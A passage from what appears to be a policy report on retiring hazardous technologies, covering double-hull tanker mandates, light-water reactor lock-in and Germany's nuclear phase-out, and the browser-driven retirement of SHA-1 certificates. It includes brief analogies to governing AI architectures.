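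The rules succeeded in changing the fleet. Double-hull ships made up 4% of the world's tankers in 1990 and 39% of tanker capacity by early 2001, and later rules removed nearly all the remaining single hulls. The amount of oil this kept out of the sea is harder to estimate.

### What a second hull does

A double hull has a second steel wall inside the first, along the bottom and both sides. In large ships the walls are about 2 metres apart. The gap never holds oil, though a ship without cargo fills it with seawater to stay steady. If a rock or another ship tears the outer hull but doesn't reach the inner one, no oil escapes. The *double hull tanker review* by PWSRCAC, a citizens' council in the part of Alaska where the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground, notes that this has happened in a number of accidents.

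A second hull does not prevent accidents, and it does little against fires, explosions or faulty equipment. A hard enough impact also breaks both hulls. ITOPF's *Oil Tanker Spill Statistics 2025* (2026), from a tanker owners' organisation that advises on spills, counts 480 spills of more than 700 tonnes since 1970. Collisions and groundings caused 294 of them, fires and explosions caused 54, and structural failure of the ship caused 60.

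### The Oil Pollution Act and access to American ports

The *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 37,000 tonnes of oil. That ranks only 36th on ITOPF's list, but the public outcry led Congress to pass the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. Any tanker ordered from 30 June 1990 needed a double hull to operate in American waters. Existing single-hull tankers had to leave those waters at an age that depended on their size and fell over time. The table uses the text of the law as given in the National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998), a review Congress had requested. Gross tons measure a ship's internal volume.

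| Size in gross tons | Age limit in 1995 | Age limit in 2000 | Age limit in 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 to 14,999 | 40 years | 35 years | 25 years |
| 15,000 to 29,999 | 40 years | 30 years | 25 years |
| 30,000 or more | 28 years | 23 years | 23 years |

For example, a 50,000-ton ship delivered in mid-1975 had to leave in 1999, when it turned 24, while a 20,000-ton ship of the same age could stay until January 2003. Ships with only a double bottom or only double sides got five extra years. The law barred all remaining single-hull ships of 5,000 tons or more starting in 2010, and those with a double bottom or double sides starting in 2015.

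Retiring ships by age kept the cost down, because owners would have scrapped many of them at about that age anyway. Few tankers over 25 years old traded to the United States even before the law. As with catalytic converters and leaded petrol, normal turnover removed much of the old equipment, and the rule determined what replaced it.

A ship normally follows the construction rules of its flag state, the country where it is registered, and owners can choose a lenient one. In 2000, only 95 of the world's more than 3,500 tankers were registered in the United States. But the country imported nearly 11 million barrels of oil a day, much of it in foreign ships, so Congress applied its 1990 double-hull rule to every tanker that entered American waters. The United States had tried and failed in 1973 to get double bottoms into an international treaty, but it could pass the 1990 rule without other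 countries' votes. Most tankers might have to call at an American port at some point, so the American rule set the standard for the world, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Environmental Performance of Tanker Designs in Collision and Grounding* (2001).

Congress gave up some of this leverage by allowing single-hull tankers, until 2015, to unload at an offshore deepwater port or transfer their oil to other ships more than 60 miles from the coast. International rules also let old tankers sail until they were 30 if they carried less oil in some tanks, so that a hole would let water in rather than oil out. The National Research Council concluded that the two provisions together had virtually cancelled the American age limit for the largest single-hull ships that could use them.

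### The international rules

The United States proposed double hulls to the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, in November 1990. In March 1992, IMO's members adopted the requirement for large tankers ordered from July 1993 onward. They also agreed to retire existing single-hull tankers when they were 25 or 30 years old. IMO's *Construction Requirements for Oil Tankers* explains that shipyards couldn't have converted the whole fleet at once without severely disrupting trade.

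The new rules would take effect unless more than a third of the treaty's members objected, according to the shipping news service Marine Link. Under the Rotterdam Convention, by contrast, a single country can keep asbestos off the list.

Two accidents then sped up the timetable. The *Erika* broke apart off France in December 1999, and in April 2001 IMO's members agreed to retire most single-hull tankers by 2015. The *Prestige* sank off Spain in November 2002 and spilled about 63,000 tonnes of oil. Spain responded with its own entry ban, according to the shipping insurer Steamship Mutual (2003). In April 2003 the 15 members of the European Union proposed a faster international phase-out and an immediate end to carrying heavy oil in single-hull tankers. In December IMO's members moved the main deadline to 2010 and banned most single-hull tankers from carrying heavy oil from April 2005.

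Flag states could still let some tankers that passed a detailed survey operate until 2015 or until they were 25 years old, whichever came first. But port states could deny these tankers entry.

The *Erika* and the *Prestige* were 24 and 26 years old, and both broke up after their structures failed in heavy seas. A second hull mainly protects against collisions and groundings, so these accidents supported scrapping old ships more than requiring double hulls. ITOPF reports that structural failure has caused a much smaller share of spills since the 1990s. The removal of old ships could explain this, but so could better maintenance and inspection.

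### The dispute over equivalent designs

The international rules accepted a double hull or an approved alternative. The main alternative was the mid-deck tanker, which Japan proposed. It has double sides but a single bottom, and a horizontal deck divides its cargo tanks into upper and lower halves.

The design relies on water pressure. Suppose a tanker's bottom is 15 metres below the surface and the oil in its tanks is 20 metres deep. A cubic metre of oil weighs about 0.85 tonnes and a cubic metre of seawater about 1.025 tonnes. At the bottom, the oil pushes out with a pressure of 17 tonnes per square metre, and the sea pushes in with about 15.4. If a rock makes a hole there, oil escapes until it is about 18 metres deep, so the tank loses about a tenth of its contents. With a deck 10 metres above the bottom, the oil below the deck pushes out with 8.5 tonnes per square metre, so water comes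 in through the hole and most of the oil floats above it and stays in the ship.

A double hull is more likely than alternative designs to prevent a spill entirely, but it can lose more oil in a severe grounding. Engineers therefore compare designs on the chance of no spill, the average spill size and the size of the worst spills. In 1992 the US Coast Guard found that some alternatives had smaller average and worst spills than double hulls, but that all of them were more likely to spill some oil.

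An IMO study concluded that mid-deck and double-hull tankers were equivalent in the total amount of oil they would spill. The United States objected, partly because nobody had ever built a mid-deck tanker. IMO later combined three measures of oil spillage into a single score, choosing the weights so that the two designs would score equally. The Coast Guard gave priority to the chance of no spill, because it read the Clean Water Act as forbidding any discharge of oil. The Transportation Research Board pointed out that neither approach measured environmental damage.

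Congress had asked the board to find a better method. The board's committee simulated 80,000 collisions and groundings of single-hull and double-hull ships, and 11,200 spills in different weather at four American sites. It measured the spills' effects, such as the area of the slick and the length of oiled shoreline. A simulated spill of 50 million gallons was only about 8 times as damaging as one of 500,000 gallons, although it contained 100 times as much oil.

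Suppose one ship spills nothing in nine accidents and 50 million gallons in the tenth, while another spills 500,000 gallons in each of its ten accidents. The second ship spills a tenth as much oil in total, but if a 500,000-gallon spill counts as one unit of damage, it causes 10 units and the first ship causes about 8. The committee's result gives some support to the Coast Guard's emphasis on avoiding spills altogether. It doesn't settle the dispute, because the committee didn't test the mid-deck tanker and warned that its accident models weren't fully validated.

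American law left little room for comparing double hulls with other designs. Ten comments on the U.S. Coast Guard's rule asked the agency to allow alternatives. It replied in *Double Hull Standards for Vessels Carrying Oil in Bulk* (1995) that the Oil Pollution Act accepted only double hulls and that Congress would have to amend the act to allow anything else. In 2004 Congress ordered the government to publish an index for comparing other designs with double hulls, but the U.S. Code still requires a double hull.

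### What the design standard gained and lost

The American rule was easy to enforce because an inspector could check a double hull against minimum distances between the two layers of steel. A regulator judging whether another design is equally safe needs detailed plans, a model of how the ship breaks in an accident and a decision about which kinds of spill matter most.

The rule also discouraged alternatives, even outside the United States. IMO approved the mid-deck tanker in 1992 and a Swedish variation called the Coulombi Egg in 1997, but by 2001 nobody had built either. Ships of either design couldn't have entered American ports. Inventors sent the Coast Guard 14 more proposals between 1992 and 1999, including concrete hulls and flexible tank liners, and it approved none of them. By then shipping companies had invested heavily in double hulls and had little reason to campaign for anything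 else, so the phase-out had replaced lock-in to single hulls with lock-in to double hulls.

The rejected tanker designs may have been better or worse than the double hull, and the American rule gave companies little reason to find out. A 1991 study of 17 designs found that none was best in every accident and that the double hull was among the best value for money, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *NRC* (1991).

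Writing the design into law also had odd results. The legal definition of oil included vegetable oil, so ships carrying it in bulk also needed double hulls. The U.S. Coast Guard said it had no power to make exceptions. Congress had to pass separate laws to clarify that the rule didn't cover offshore supply ships and small fishing boats.

More seriously, a ship could comply with the rule and still be badly designed. Some early double-hull tankers had cargo tanks that spanned the full width of the cargo space, with no wall down the middle. A single hole could empty the whole tank, and the oil could shift from side to side during loading and make the ship unstable.

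The National Research Council calculated that double-hull tankers with undivided tanks would spill about twice as much oil on average as those with divided tanks, and more than single-hull tankers in the worst accidents. More than half of the double-hull tankers below the largest sizes had undivided tanks. Four of the 19 double-hull designs the council analysed could become unstable during loading or unloading, and several ships had become unstable at terminals. The council recommended adding performance standards for spills and stability, and IMO began work on both. Combining a required design with performance standards keeps the simple inspection but also tests whether the design limits spills and keeps ships stable.

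### Did double hulls reduce spills?

Between 1991 and 1995, ships spilled less oil in American waters than in earlier five-year periods, and no tanker or barge had a spill of more than a million gallons. The double-hull rule can't explain this, because the first single-hull tankers didn't have to retire until 1995, and the Coast Guard's final safety rules for the remaining ones came out in 1996 and 1997.

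The National Research Council credited several other changes. The Oil Pollution Act had increased shipowners' liability, which made them more careful, and some major oil companies left the tanker business largely to avoid the risk. Ports, the companies that hire tankers, and the societies that certify ships had also tightened their checks. The council didn't estimate how much each change contributed.

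The most direct evidence on the hull itself comes from *The effectiveness of double hulls in reducing vessel-accident oil spillage*, by Yip, Talley and Jin. They studied accidents that the Coast Guard investigated from 2001 to 2008. Because most accidents spill no oil, they used a tobit regression, a statistical method for data with many zeros. On average, a double hull reduced the size of the spill by 62% in tanker accidents and by 20% in barge accidents.

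These figures are consistent with the engineering calculations, but double-hull ships also tended to be newer, and a regression can only correct for differences that appear in its data. The study does not address whether double hulls affect how often accidents happen. The smaller effect on barges matters because barges accounted for about half of the oil that vessels spilled in American waters from 1991 to 1995, and tankers for only about 10%.

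The worldwide figures from ITOPF cover a longer period. Large spills are those of more than 700 tonnes:

| Period | Large spills per year | Tonnes spilled per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 24.5 | 319,500 |
| 1980s | 9.4 | 117,500 |
| 1990s | 7.7 | 113,400 |
| 2000s | 3.2 | 19,600 |
| 2010s | 1.8 | 16,400 |
| 2020–2025 | 2.3 | 7,000 |

The number of large spills fell by more than 60% between the 1970s and the 1980s, before governments required double hulls. It fell by more than half between the 1990s and the 2000s, as double hulls spread. But IMO's members were also retiring old ships then, and navigation was improving, so double hulls can't explain the whole decline. The tonnage figures are even harder to interpret, because a few disasters dominate them. Ten accidents caused 73% of the oil spilled in the 1990s.

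Even if double hulls reduce spills, they may not be worth the cost. The National Research Council estimated that double-hull tankers cost 9 to 17% more to build than single-hull tankers and 5 to 13% more to operate and maintain. Replacing the world's fleet of about 3,000 single-hull tankers with double-hull ships and running them for 20 years would cost about $30 billion more than using new single-hull ships.

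Brown and Savage (1996), in *The economics of double-hulled tankers*, compared the costs of the American requirement with the value of the oil spill damage it would prevent. In their most likely scenario, the benefits were 20% of the costs. The benefits were less than half of the costs even if double hulls prevented every spill from collisions and groundings, and each gallon would otherwise have done as much damage as a gallon spilled by the *Exxon Valdez*.

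*Dynamic Economic Analysis of Marine Pollution Prevention Technologies* (Jin, Kite-Powell and Broadus, 1994) found that preventing accidents with electronic charts, which help crews avoid running aground, might be far more cost-effective than fitting double hulls.

These studies strongly challenge the rule, but they were forecasts from its early years, and their results depend on how many rare disasters would have happened without it. The rule was easier to accept politically than economically because its cost was spread thinly. The $30 billion came to about 10 cents per barrel, or 0.5 to 1% of the delivered price of oil.

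### Old tankers outside normal oversight

Since 2022, many older tankers have carried Russian oil outside the usual Western systems of insurance and inspection, as others already did for Iran and Venezuela. The owners of this "shadow fleet" often hide their identities and change their ships' flags frequently. American and European port authorities have little leverage over ships that never visit their ports.

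The design standard has held up better than the rest of the system. All new tankers have needed double hulls or an approved alternative since 1996, according to the University of Oregon's database of environmental treaties, so even a 25-year-old ship in the shadow fleet should meet that standard. The hull stays with the ship when it changes owner or flag, much as an architecture stays with a copied AI model. But a double hull doesn't guarantee that the new owner will repair corroded steel, train the crew or pay for a spill.

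ITOPF recorded six large tanker spills in 2024, the most in any year since 1997, and three in 2025. Its published figures don't show how many of the tankers involved belonged to the shadow fleet, and they exclude spills caused by acts of war.

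## Nuclear reactors: an early choice of design and Germany's exit

A nuclear reactor splits uranium atoms and uses the heat to make steam, which drives a turbine. Ordinary water, which engineers call light water, cools more than four-fifths of the world's power reactors. The economist Robin Cowan argued that the light-water design won largely because the US Navy wanted it for submarines.

Germany later gave up nuclear power altogether. Its government agreed on a phase-out with the industry in 2000, postponed it in 2010 and sped it up in 2011, and the last three reactors closed in April 2023. Economists and campaigners still disagree about whether the phase-out made Germans safer, because coal replaced part of the lost electricity.

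### The rival designs

Neutrons from a split uranium atom usually have to slow down before they can easily split another. The material that slows them is called the moderator, and the fluid that carries away the heat is the coolant. In a light-water reactor, the same water does both jobs.

| Design | Coolant | Moderator | Safety advantage its supporters claim | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
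| Light water | Ordinary water | Ordinary water | The chain reaction stops if the water drains away | High pressure, and the fuel can melt within hours without cooling |
| Heavy water (Canada) | Water with a heavier form of hydrogen | The same | A separate tank of cool water can absorb heat in an accident | The reaction can speed up at first if the coolant boils |
| Gas and graphite (Britain, France) | Carbon dioxide | Graphite | The core heats up slowly, and gas can't boil away | Large and expensive to build |
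| High-temperature gas | Helium | Graphite | Coated fuel withstands about 1,600°C | Few commercial plants, with poor records |
| Liquid metal | Sodium | Graphite or none | Works near normal air pressure | Sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water |

The safety argument is mostly about what happens after a reactor shuts down. A reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat still produces about 200 just after the chain reaction stops, because the waste in its fuel is radioactive. A day later it still produces about 15. If the pumps fail, a large light-water core can melt, as happened at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011.

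Some of the rival designs can withstand the loss of their pumps. In 1986 American engineers disabled the automatic shutdown of a small sodium-cooled reactor in Idaho and switched off its main pumps at full power. The core heated up and expanded, which stopped the chain reaction, and nothing was damaged. In 2023 Chinese engineers cut off the cooling of two high-temperature gas reactors, which also cooled down by themselves. These tests are good evidence for the safety claims, but all the reactors were small, and a bigger core loses heat less easily because it has less surface area relative to its volume.

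### How light water got ahead

*Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) uses the history of these designs to illustrate Arthur's theory of increasing returns. Light water got its early lead from the Navy. Captain Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's reactor programme, needed a compact, dependable reactor for submarines. The first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, went to sea in 1955 with a light-water reactor. The Navy also tried a liquid-sodium system in a second submarine, the *Seawolf*, but replaced it with light water after it leaked.

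Meanwhile, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency in charge of American nuclear technology, wanted a civilian power station quickly, partly for prestige. Rickover's team already had a light-water design from a cancelled aircraft carrier project and adapted it for a power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, which opened in 1957. A power station has plenty of room, so compactness mattered much less than in a submarine.

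Public money then supported the young industry. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017), the AEC's research accounted for about 20% of all federal research spending just after the war and about 10% by the early 1960s. On average, around 40% of the AEC's share went to power reactors, which suggests that they received roughly 4 to 8% of all federal research spending. The policy's stated aims were cheap energy for industry and a technological lead for the United States.

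The government also limited companies' liability for accidents through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The department calls the value of this subsidy highly uncertain, but estimates that through 2005 it was worth at least as much as the AEC's entire research budget for civilian power reactors from 1954 to 1972. The act covered every design, so it didn't favour light water directly, but it made nuclear power attractive to utilities when light water was the design most ready to sell.

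General Electric and Westinghouse also subsidized light-water reactors themselves, selling about a dozen plants at fixed prices between 1963 and 1966 and losing hundreds of millions of dollars on them. American utilities ordered about 50 reactors in 1966 and 1967, before any of the fixed-price plants had started running. The companies selling below cost already had the leading technology, whereas Liebowitz and Margolis had argued that the owner of a better technology could break a lock-in by selling below cost.

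The US government also helped spread the design abroad. Under a 1958 agreement, it offered European utilities cheap loans and guaranteed fuel supplies if they built American reactors. Cowan argues that light water was entrenched by the time the rival designs were ready for the market.

*The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* says that dependence on light water kept engineers from developing a safer reactor even after severe accidents. Manufacturers improved light-water reactors with stronger containment buildings and more backup cooling, but the underlying design still needed cooling after shutdown.

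### Was light water the worse design?

Cowan wrote that people considered light water reactors inferior to other technologies. It is harder to show that they were inferior than that the Navy influenced the choice, because no rival design had as much funding or experience behind it.

Technical problems, as well as the Navy's early choice, held back the rival designs. The AEC tried some of them in its five-year programme of 1954, which covered five kinds of reactor, including two that used sodium. But an experimental sodium reactor in California suffered fuel damage in 1959, and part of the core of the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit melted in 1966. Fort St. Vrain, a high-temperature gas reactor in Colorado, produced only about 15% of its potential output before it closed in 1989.

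Britain and France had built their own gas-cooled reactors, partly because these could run on natural uranium, while light-water reactors need enriched fuel. France switched to light water in 1969 after its state electricity company concluded that this would be cheaper. Britain persisted with an improved gas-cooled design, but one of the plants, ordered in 1965, produced no electricity until 1983. Both countries' experience suggests that light water had advantages, but it doesn't show that light water was better from the start, since American companies had spent years improving it by 1969.

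Canada is evidence against a complete lock-in. It kept developing heavy-water reactors, ran them successfully for decades and exported them to several countries. A rival design could survive with government funding, though heavy-water reactors never took much of the world market.

Cowan therefore explains convincingly how light water got ahead, but his case that the world ended up with a worse reactor is only suggestive. An AI architecture could become dominant the same way, by being ready first for customers who care little about oversight.

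### Germany changes its mind twice

A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens took office in Germany in 1998 and promised to phase out nuclear power. The country then had 19 working reactors, according to World Nuclear News' *A guide*. The environment ministry (BMUV) said in *New Atomic Energy Act enters into force* that its risks made nuclear power unacceptable in the long term.

The government reached a deal with the electricity companies in June 2000, signed it a year later and put it into law in April 2002. The law banned new nuclear power plants and gave each existing reactor a quota of electricity it could still produce. The quotas, counted from January 2000, totalled 2,623 billion kilowatt-hours, about 15 years' output at the rate then. *Operating times*, from the federal office for nuclear waste (BASE), says this gave each reactor a total life of about 32 years. Companies could transfer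 quota from old reactors to newer ones.

The quotas let companies choose the cheapest way to close their plants, much as lead credits did for refineries. But the law set no final date, so a company could make its quota last longer by running its reactor less, and hope that the next government would be friendlier to nuclear power.

BASE says the original phase-out had lacked a lasting political consensus. Angela Merkel's new coalition, which took office in 2009, kept the goal of an eventual exit but called nuclear power a "bridging technology" on the way to renewable energy. In December 2010 the coalition raised the quotas enough to keep reactors running for an average of 12 more years.

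Three months later, a tsunami caused meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima in Japan. Merkel's government ordered the shutdown of Germany's seven oldest reactors. These never restarted, nor did an eighth that was already out of service. Parliament then cancelled the extension and gave the other nine reactors fixed closing dates.

| Law | What it did | When the last reactor was due to close |
|---|---|---|
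| 2002 | Limited each reactor's remaining output | No fixed date, but probably the early 2020s |
| 2010 | Raised the limits | Probably the mid-2030s |
| 2011 | Closed eight reactors and set dates for nine | End of 2022 |
| 2022 | Let the last three run a little longer during the gas crisis | 15 April 2023 |

The 2011 law set a final date close to what the 2002 law would have produced, although it is often remembered as a panicked response to Fukushima. Only the immediate closure of eight reactors was sudden. Merkel's conservatives, who had not supported the 2002 law, voted for the new one alongside the Social Democrats and Greens. It survived three changes of government with a delay of only three and a half months.

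### The 2016 ruling and the compensation

Electricity companies challenged the 2011 law. In December 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of it but ordered parliament to fix two violations of the companies' property rights (*The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act*, 2016).

The companies had argued that the law expropriated them. The court disagreed, because the state had restricted how they could use their reactors but had not acquired anything for itself. Lawmakers have particularly wide freedom to restrict property that affects the public as much as a nuclear plant does.

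The companies also pointed out that Fukushima had revealed no new danger in German reactors. The court accepted this but said parliament could still act. Decisions about a high-risk technology depend heavily on whether the public accepts the risk, so an event that changes only public awareness can be a reason to act. This reasoning gave the German parliament much more freedom than the EPA had when it tried to ban asbestos.

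The court treated the companies' losses differently depending on where their rights came from:

- **The extra output granted in 2010** needed no compensation. It was a political gift that the companies had done nothing to earn, and it had lasted only a few months.
- **The output allowed in 2002** did need protection, because it was itself compensation for the original phase-out. Two companies could no longer use all of theirs before the new closing dates.
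- **Money spent on reactors because of the 2010 extension** also needed some settlement, if a company had invested it between 8 December 2010 and 16 March 2011. Parliament had encouraged those investments and then reversed itself within the same term.

Parliament passed a compensation law in 2018, but it never took effect, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020). The government settled with the companies in 2021 for about €2.43 billion. According to Clean Energy Wire's *German govt decides amended nuclear law, settles disputes with plant operators*, Vattenfall received €1,425 million, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON's subsidiary PreussenElektra €42.5 million. About €2.3 billion of the total was for electricity that Vattenfall and RWE could no longer produce in their own plants. In return, the companies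 dropped all their lawsuits over the phase-out.

Much of this bill came from parliament changing its policy. If it had kept to the 2002 law, the companies could have used up their quotas, and nobody would have invested in an extension. A government that approved an AI architecture and banned it soon afterwards would run the same risk, at least in a country with similar protection for property.

### What replaced the nuclear electricity

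German reactors produced about 140 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2010, more than a fifth of the country's total. By 2024 they produced none. Over the same period, annual output from renewables rose by about 180 TWh, more than the nuclear output lost, and output from coal fell by more than 150 TWh.

The last three reactors were a small part of this. They generated 29.5 TWh in their final year, according to innovation4e's *One year after the nuclear phase out in Germany* (2024). In the year after they closed, renewable output rose by about 30 TWh and fossil output fell by roughly a quarter, partly because industry used less electricity.

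Germany also began to import more electricity than it exported. Clean Energy Wire's *Germany's nuclear exit one year after* reports a swing from 21 TWh of net exports to 22 TWh of net imports in 2023. The country had enough power stations to meet its own demand, but buying from its neighbours was often cheaper. Agora Energiewende, a think tank that supports the move to renewables, puts the imports at about 5% of demand.

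In 2025, wind and solar produced more electricity than fossil fuels in Germany for the first time, at 225 TWh compared with 217 TWh (Nam and Gabbatiss, 2026, *Wind and solar power overtake fossil fuels in Germany for first time*).

These totals rule out the claim that Germany simply swapped nuclear power for coal, but they don't show what would have happened if the reactors had stayed open. If the last three reactors had displaced only coal, they would have avoided roughly 25 to 30 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or about 4% of Germany's emissions. The actual reduction would have been smaller, because the reactors would also have displaced gas and imports.

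### The estimate of deaths from air pollution

In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated how power stations would have run if the reactors closed after Fukushima had stayed open. They used a machine-learning model, trained on hourly operating data, to predict how much each plant tends to produce at a given level of demand, renewable output and fuel prices.

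Suppose Germany needs 70 gigawatts on a winter evening. With all its reactors open, nuclear power supplies 20 gigawatts, wind and solar 15, and other plants 35. If 8 gigawatts of nuclear capacity close, the model might predict that coal will replace 5, gas 1 and imports 2. The economists repeated this kind of comparison hour by hour, then calculated the damage from estimates of each plant's pollution and the number of people exposed to it.

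A US study found that coal and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear output. Its 2019 draft estimated about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution and a total cost of $12 billion a year. The published version lowered the cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, and still attributed most of it to deaths from air pollution. Even €3 billion is more than the government paid the electricity companies in total. The closures also raised electricity prices, which increased most producers' profits at the expense of consumers, according to World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out*.

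The estimate assumes that wind and solar output would have been the same without the closures. There is a good case for this in the short run, because German law already guaranteed renewables a price and priority on the grid, but it is more doubtful over a longer period. The Social Democrats and Greens who passed the first phase-out also passed the main renewable energy law in 2000, and the planned exit gave investors a reason to expect a market for new power. If keeping the reactors would have slowed the growth of renewables, the economists overestimated the cost of closing them, but nobody has a reliable way to measure this effect.

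### Was it a hazard worth removing?

Supporters of the exit can accept that coal kills more people in a normal year. They worry about a rare disaster that could make part of a densely populated country uninhabitable. Fukushima showed that this could happen in a rich country with experienced engineers, and some of Germany's oldest reactors had little protection against a crashing airliner. Average death tolls also leave out the evacuations, the lost towns and the fear that follow a major accident.

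As a rough calculation, suppose a severe accident would cost €1 trillion, several times Japan's official estimate for Fukushima. To justify a cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, the eight reactors closed in 2011 would have needed to cause such an accident about once every 125 to 333 years. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, with two accidents that released very large amounts of radioactive material. At that rate, eight reactors would have one about every 1,250 years.

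For the closures to have saved lives overall, the risk from the German reactors would therefore have had to be roughly four to ten times the historical average. That is possible, since two accidents are too few to give a reliable rate, but German reactors were probably safer than the one at Chernobyl. On this evidence, closing them while coal plants kept running probably caused more deaths than it prevented.

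Nuclear waste is a weaker argument for the early closures. Germany has no permanent site for its most dangerous waste and may not have one for decades. But it needs one anyway for the waste it already has, and running the reactors for another ten years would have added more waste without creating a new kind of problem.

The order of the closures is easier to criticise than the decision to leave nuclear power eventually. Germany didn't pass a law to end coal power until 2020, and that law allows coal plants to run until 2038. If it had closed coal plants first, it could have avoided much of the pollution and still shut its reactors later. Closing the last three reactors in 2023 is easier to defend than the 2011 closures, because those three produced much less electricity and Germany had far more wind and solar power by then.

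### The debate in 2026

The argument has continued since the last reactors closed. In March 2026, the far-right party Alternative for Germany proposed restarting nuclear power, and veterans of the anti-nuclear movement opposed it (CNA, *歐洲能源變局／另類選擇黨欲重啟核電 德國反核世代：不能再走回頭路*, 2026). In June, former plant managers and other nuclear specialists told the government that a restart was technically feasible and sensible (World Nuclear News, *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants*, 2026). In November, another group of experts called for a new energy policy that includes nuclear power (Euronews, *Kernenergie*, 2026).

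Other countries are also moving back toward nuclear power. Spain had planned to close its reactors, and in 2024 a representative of its clean energy industry said the country was following Germany. Heatmap News' *Europe’s Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) reports that conservative parties that support nuclear power won the Spanish election in late November 2026, although energy wasn't the main issue.

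A German restart would be much harder than the 2010 extension. Parliament would have to change the law again, and the companies would need new fuel, trained staff and safety approvals. In 2010 the reactors were still running, so a vote was enough to keep them open. The owners have since begun dismantling them, and each component they remove makes a restart more expensive.

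## Weak cryptography: retiring an insecure design from software

Cryptography keeps data secret and lets computers check who sent it. Its algorithms are published mathematics that anyone can copy for free, so a government can't retire one by inspecting factories or turning ships away. SHA-1, an algorithm once used in the certificates of nearly every secure website, had nearly disappeared from the web by early 2017, mainly because a few browser makers refused to accept it. Governments are now trying to replace a much larger set of algorithms before anyone builds a quantum computer that could break them.

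### Hashes, certificates and collisions

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string that serves as its fingerprint. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that sets technical standards, published a hash function called SHA-1 in 1995. SHA-1 produces 160 bits, usually written as 40 letters and digits, and changing one comma in the file produces a very different string.

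Websites use hashes in their certificates. When a browser connects to a bank, the bank's server sends a certificate, a small file that links the bank's web address to its encryption key. A company called a certificate authority has checked that the bank controls the address and has signed a hash of the certificate, which is quicker than signing the whole file. The browser recalculates the hash and, if the signature matches, treats the connection as secure.

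A collision is a pair of different files with the same hash. Suppose an attacker creates two certificates that collide, one for a harmless website and one for a bank, and a certificate authority signs the harmless one. Since the signature covers only the hash, the attacker can copy it onto the other certificate and impersonate the bank. In 2008 researchers used about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles to do this with an older hash function, MD5, and got a certificate that let them issue trusted certificates for any website. The Flame spyware, discovered in 2012, used an MD5 collision to pose as a Microsoft update.

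Collisions must exist because there are more possible files than hashes, but they should be too hard to find. In a group of 23 people, there is an even chance that two share a birthday. By the same logic, someone who calculates about 2⁸⁰ SHA-1 hashes, or a trillion trillion, will probably find two that match. In 2005 the Chinese cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang and two colleagues described a method that needed only about 2⁶⁹, or 2,000 times fewer. That was still too many to calculate in practice, so the danger was predicted but not yet demonstrated. NIST had already published a stronger family of hash functions, SHA-2, in 2002.

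### Nine years of warnings

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2005 | Researchers describe the first attack on full SHA-1 |
| 2011 | NIST discourages SHA-1 for signatures, and an industry forum advises certificate authorities to move on |
| End of 2013 | NIST disallows SHA-1 for most new government signatures |
| November 2014 | Chrome starts to mark down websites with long-lasting SHA-1 certificates |
| January 2016 | Certificate authorities stop issuing SHA-1 certificates |
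| January 2017 | Chrome stops accepting them |
| February 2017 | Researchers publish the first collision |
| End of 2030 | NIST's deadline for ending the remaining uses |

The early steps hardly affected the web. In September 2014 over 98% of certificates still used SHA-1, according to F5's *Google Leads The Way On Sunsetting SHA-1*. By then the attack was nine years old, SHA-2 had been available for twelve years, and both NIST and the CA/Browser Forum, the industry group for certificate authorities and browser makers, had told people to switch.

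Website owners had little reason to switch from SHA-1 to SHA-2. A site that switched could lose visitors with old software, such as early versions of Windows XP. It also gained almost no protection, because as long as browsers accepted SHA-1, an attacker could forge a SHA-1 certificate for any site, including one that had switched. Only the browser makers could end this risk, by having their browsers reject SHA-1 certificates.

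### The browsers refuse

Microsoft acted first. In November 2013 it told certificate authorities to stop issuing SHA-1 certificates for websites by January 2016, after which Windows would stop accepting them, according to Entrust (2014). This gave the industry a deadline, but the 98% figure dates from ten months after the announcement.

Google began penalizing delay straight away. Chromium Blog's *Gradually Sunsetting SHA-1* (2014) announced that from November, Chrome would no longer show a site as fully trustworthy if it had a SHA-1 certificate valid past 1 January 2017. Over successive versions of Chrome, these sites first got a minor warning, then lost their security icon, and in early 2015 got a red X, according to CheapSSLSecurity. Chrome had 38% of the browser market, so few businesses could ignore the warnings.

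Website owners had to spend time and money on the change. One reader of Google's *Gradually sunsetting SHA-1* (2014) pointed out that a large certificate group issued three-year certificates, so nearly every certificate it had issued since January 2014 would get the red X. Its members would have to replace these with one-year certificates, then replace those once their supplier had upgraded.

By late 2016, SHA-1 certificates accounted for less than 1% of the encrypted web traffic measured by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. The effect of Google's warnings is hard to separate from that of Microsoft's approaching deadline, but both companies had the power to refuse a certificate. Advice from organisations without that power had achieved very little.

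The browser makers also handled exemptions and cheating. In 2016 they granted something like an essential-use exemption, letting a payment company obtain a few new SHA-1 certificates because thousands of its card terminals couldn't use anything else. The same year, Mozilla found that WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority, had backdated SHA-1 certificates to get around the ban. Mozilla, Google and Apple stopped trusting WoSign's new certificates, which left it with little to sell. The penalty took months and involved no court.

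A drawback of that power is that nobody elected these companies. Facebook and Cloudflare, which carries traffic for millions of websites, warned in 2015 that the change would cut off tens of millions of people with old phones, many of them in poor countries. They proposed a special certificate for those phones, but the CA/Browser Forum didn't adopt it.

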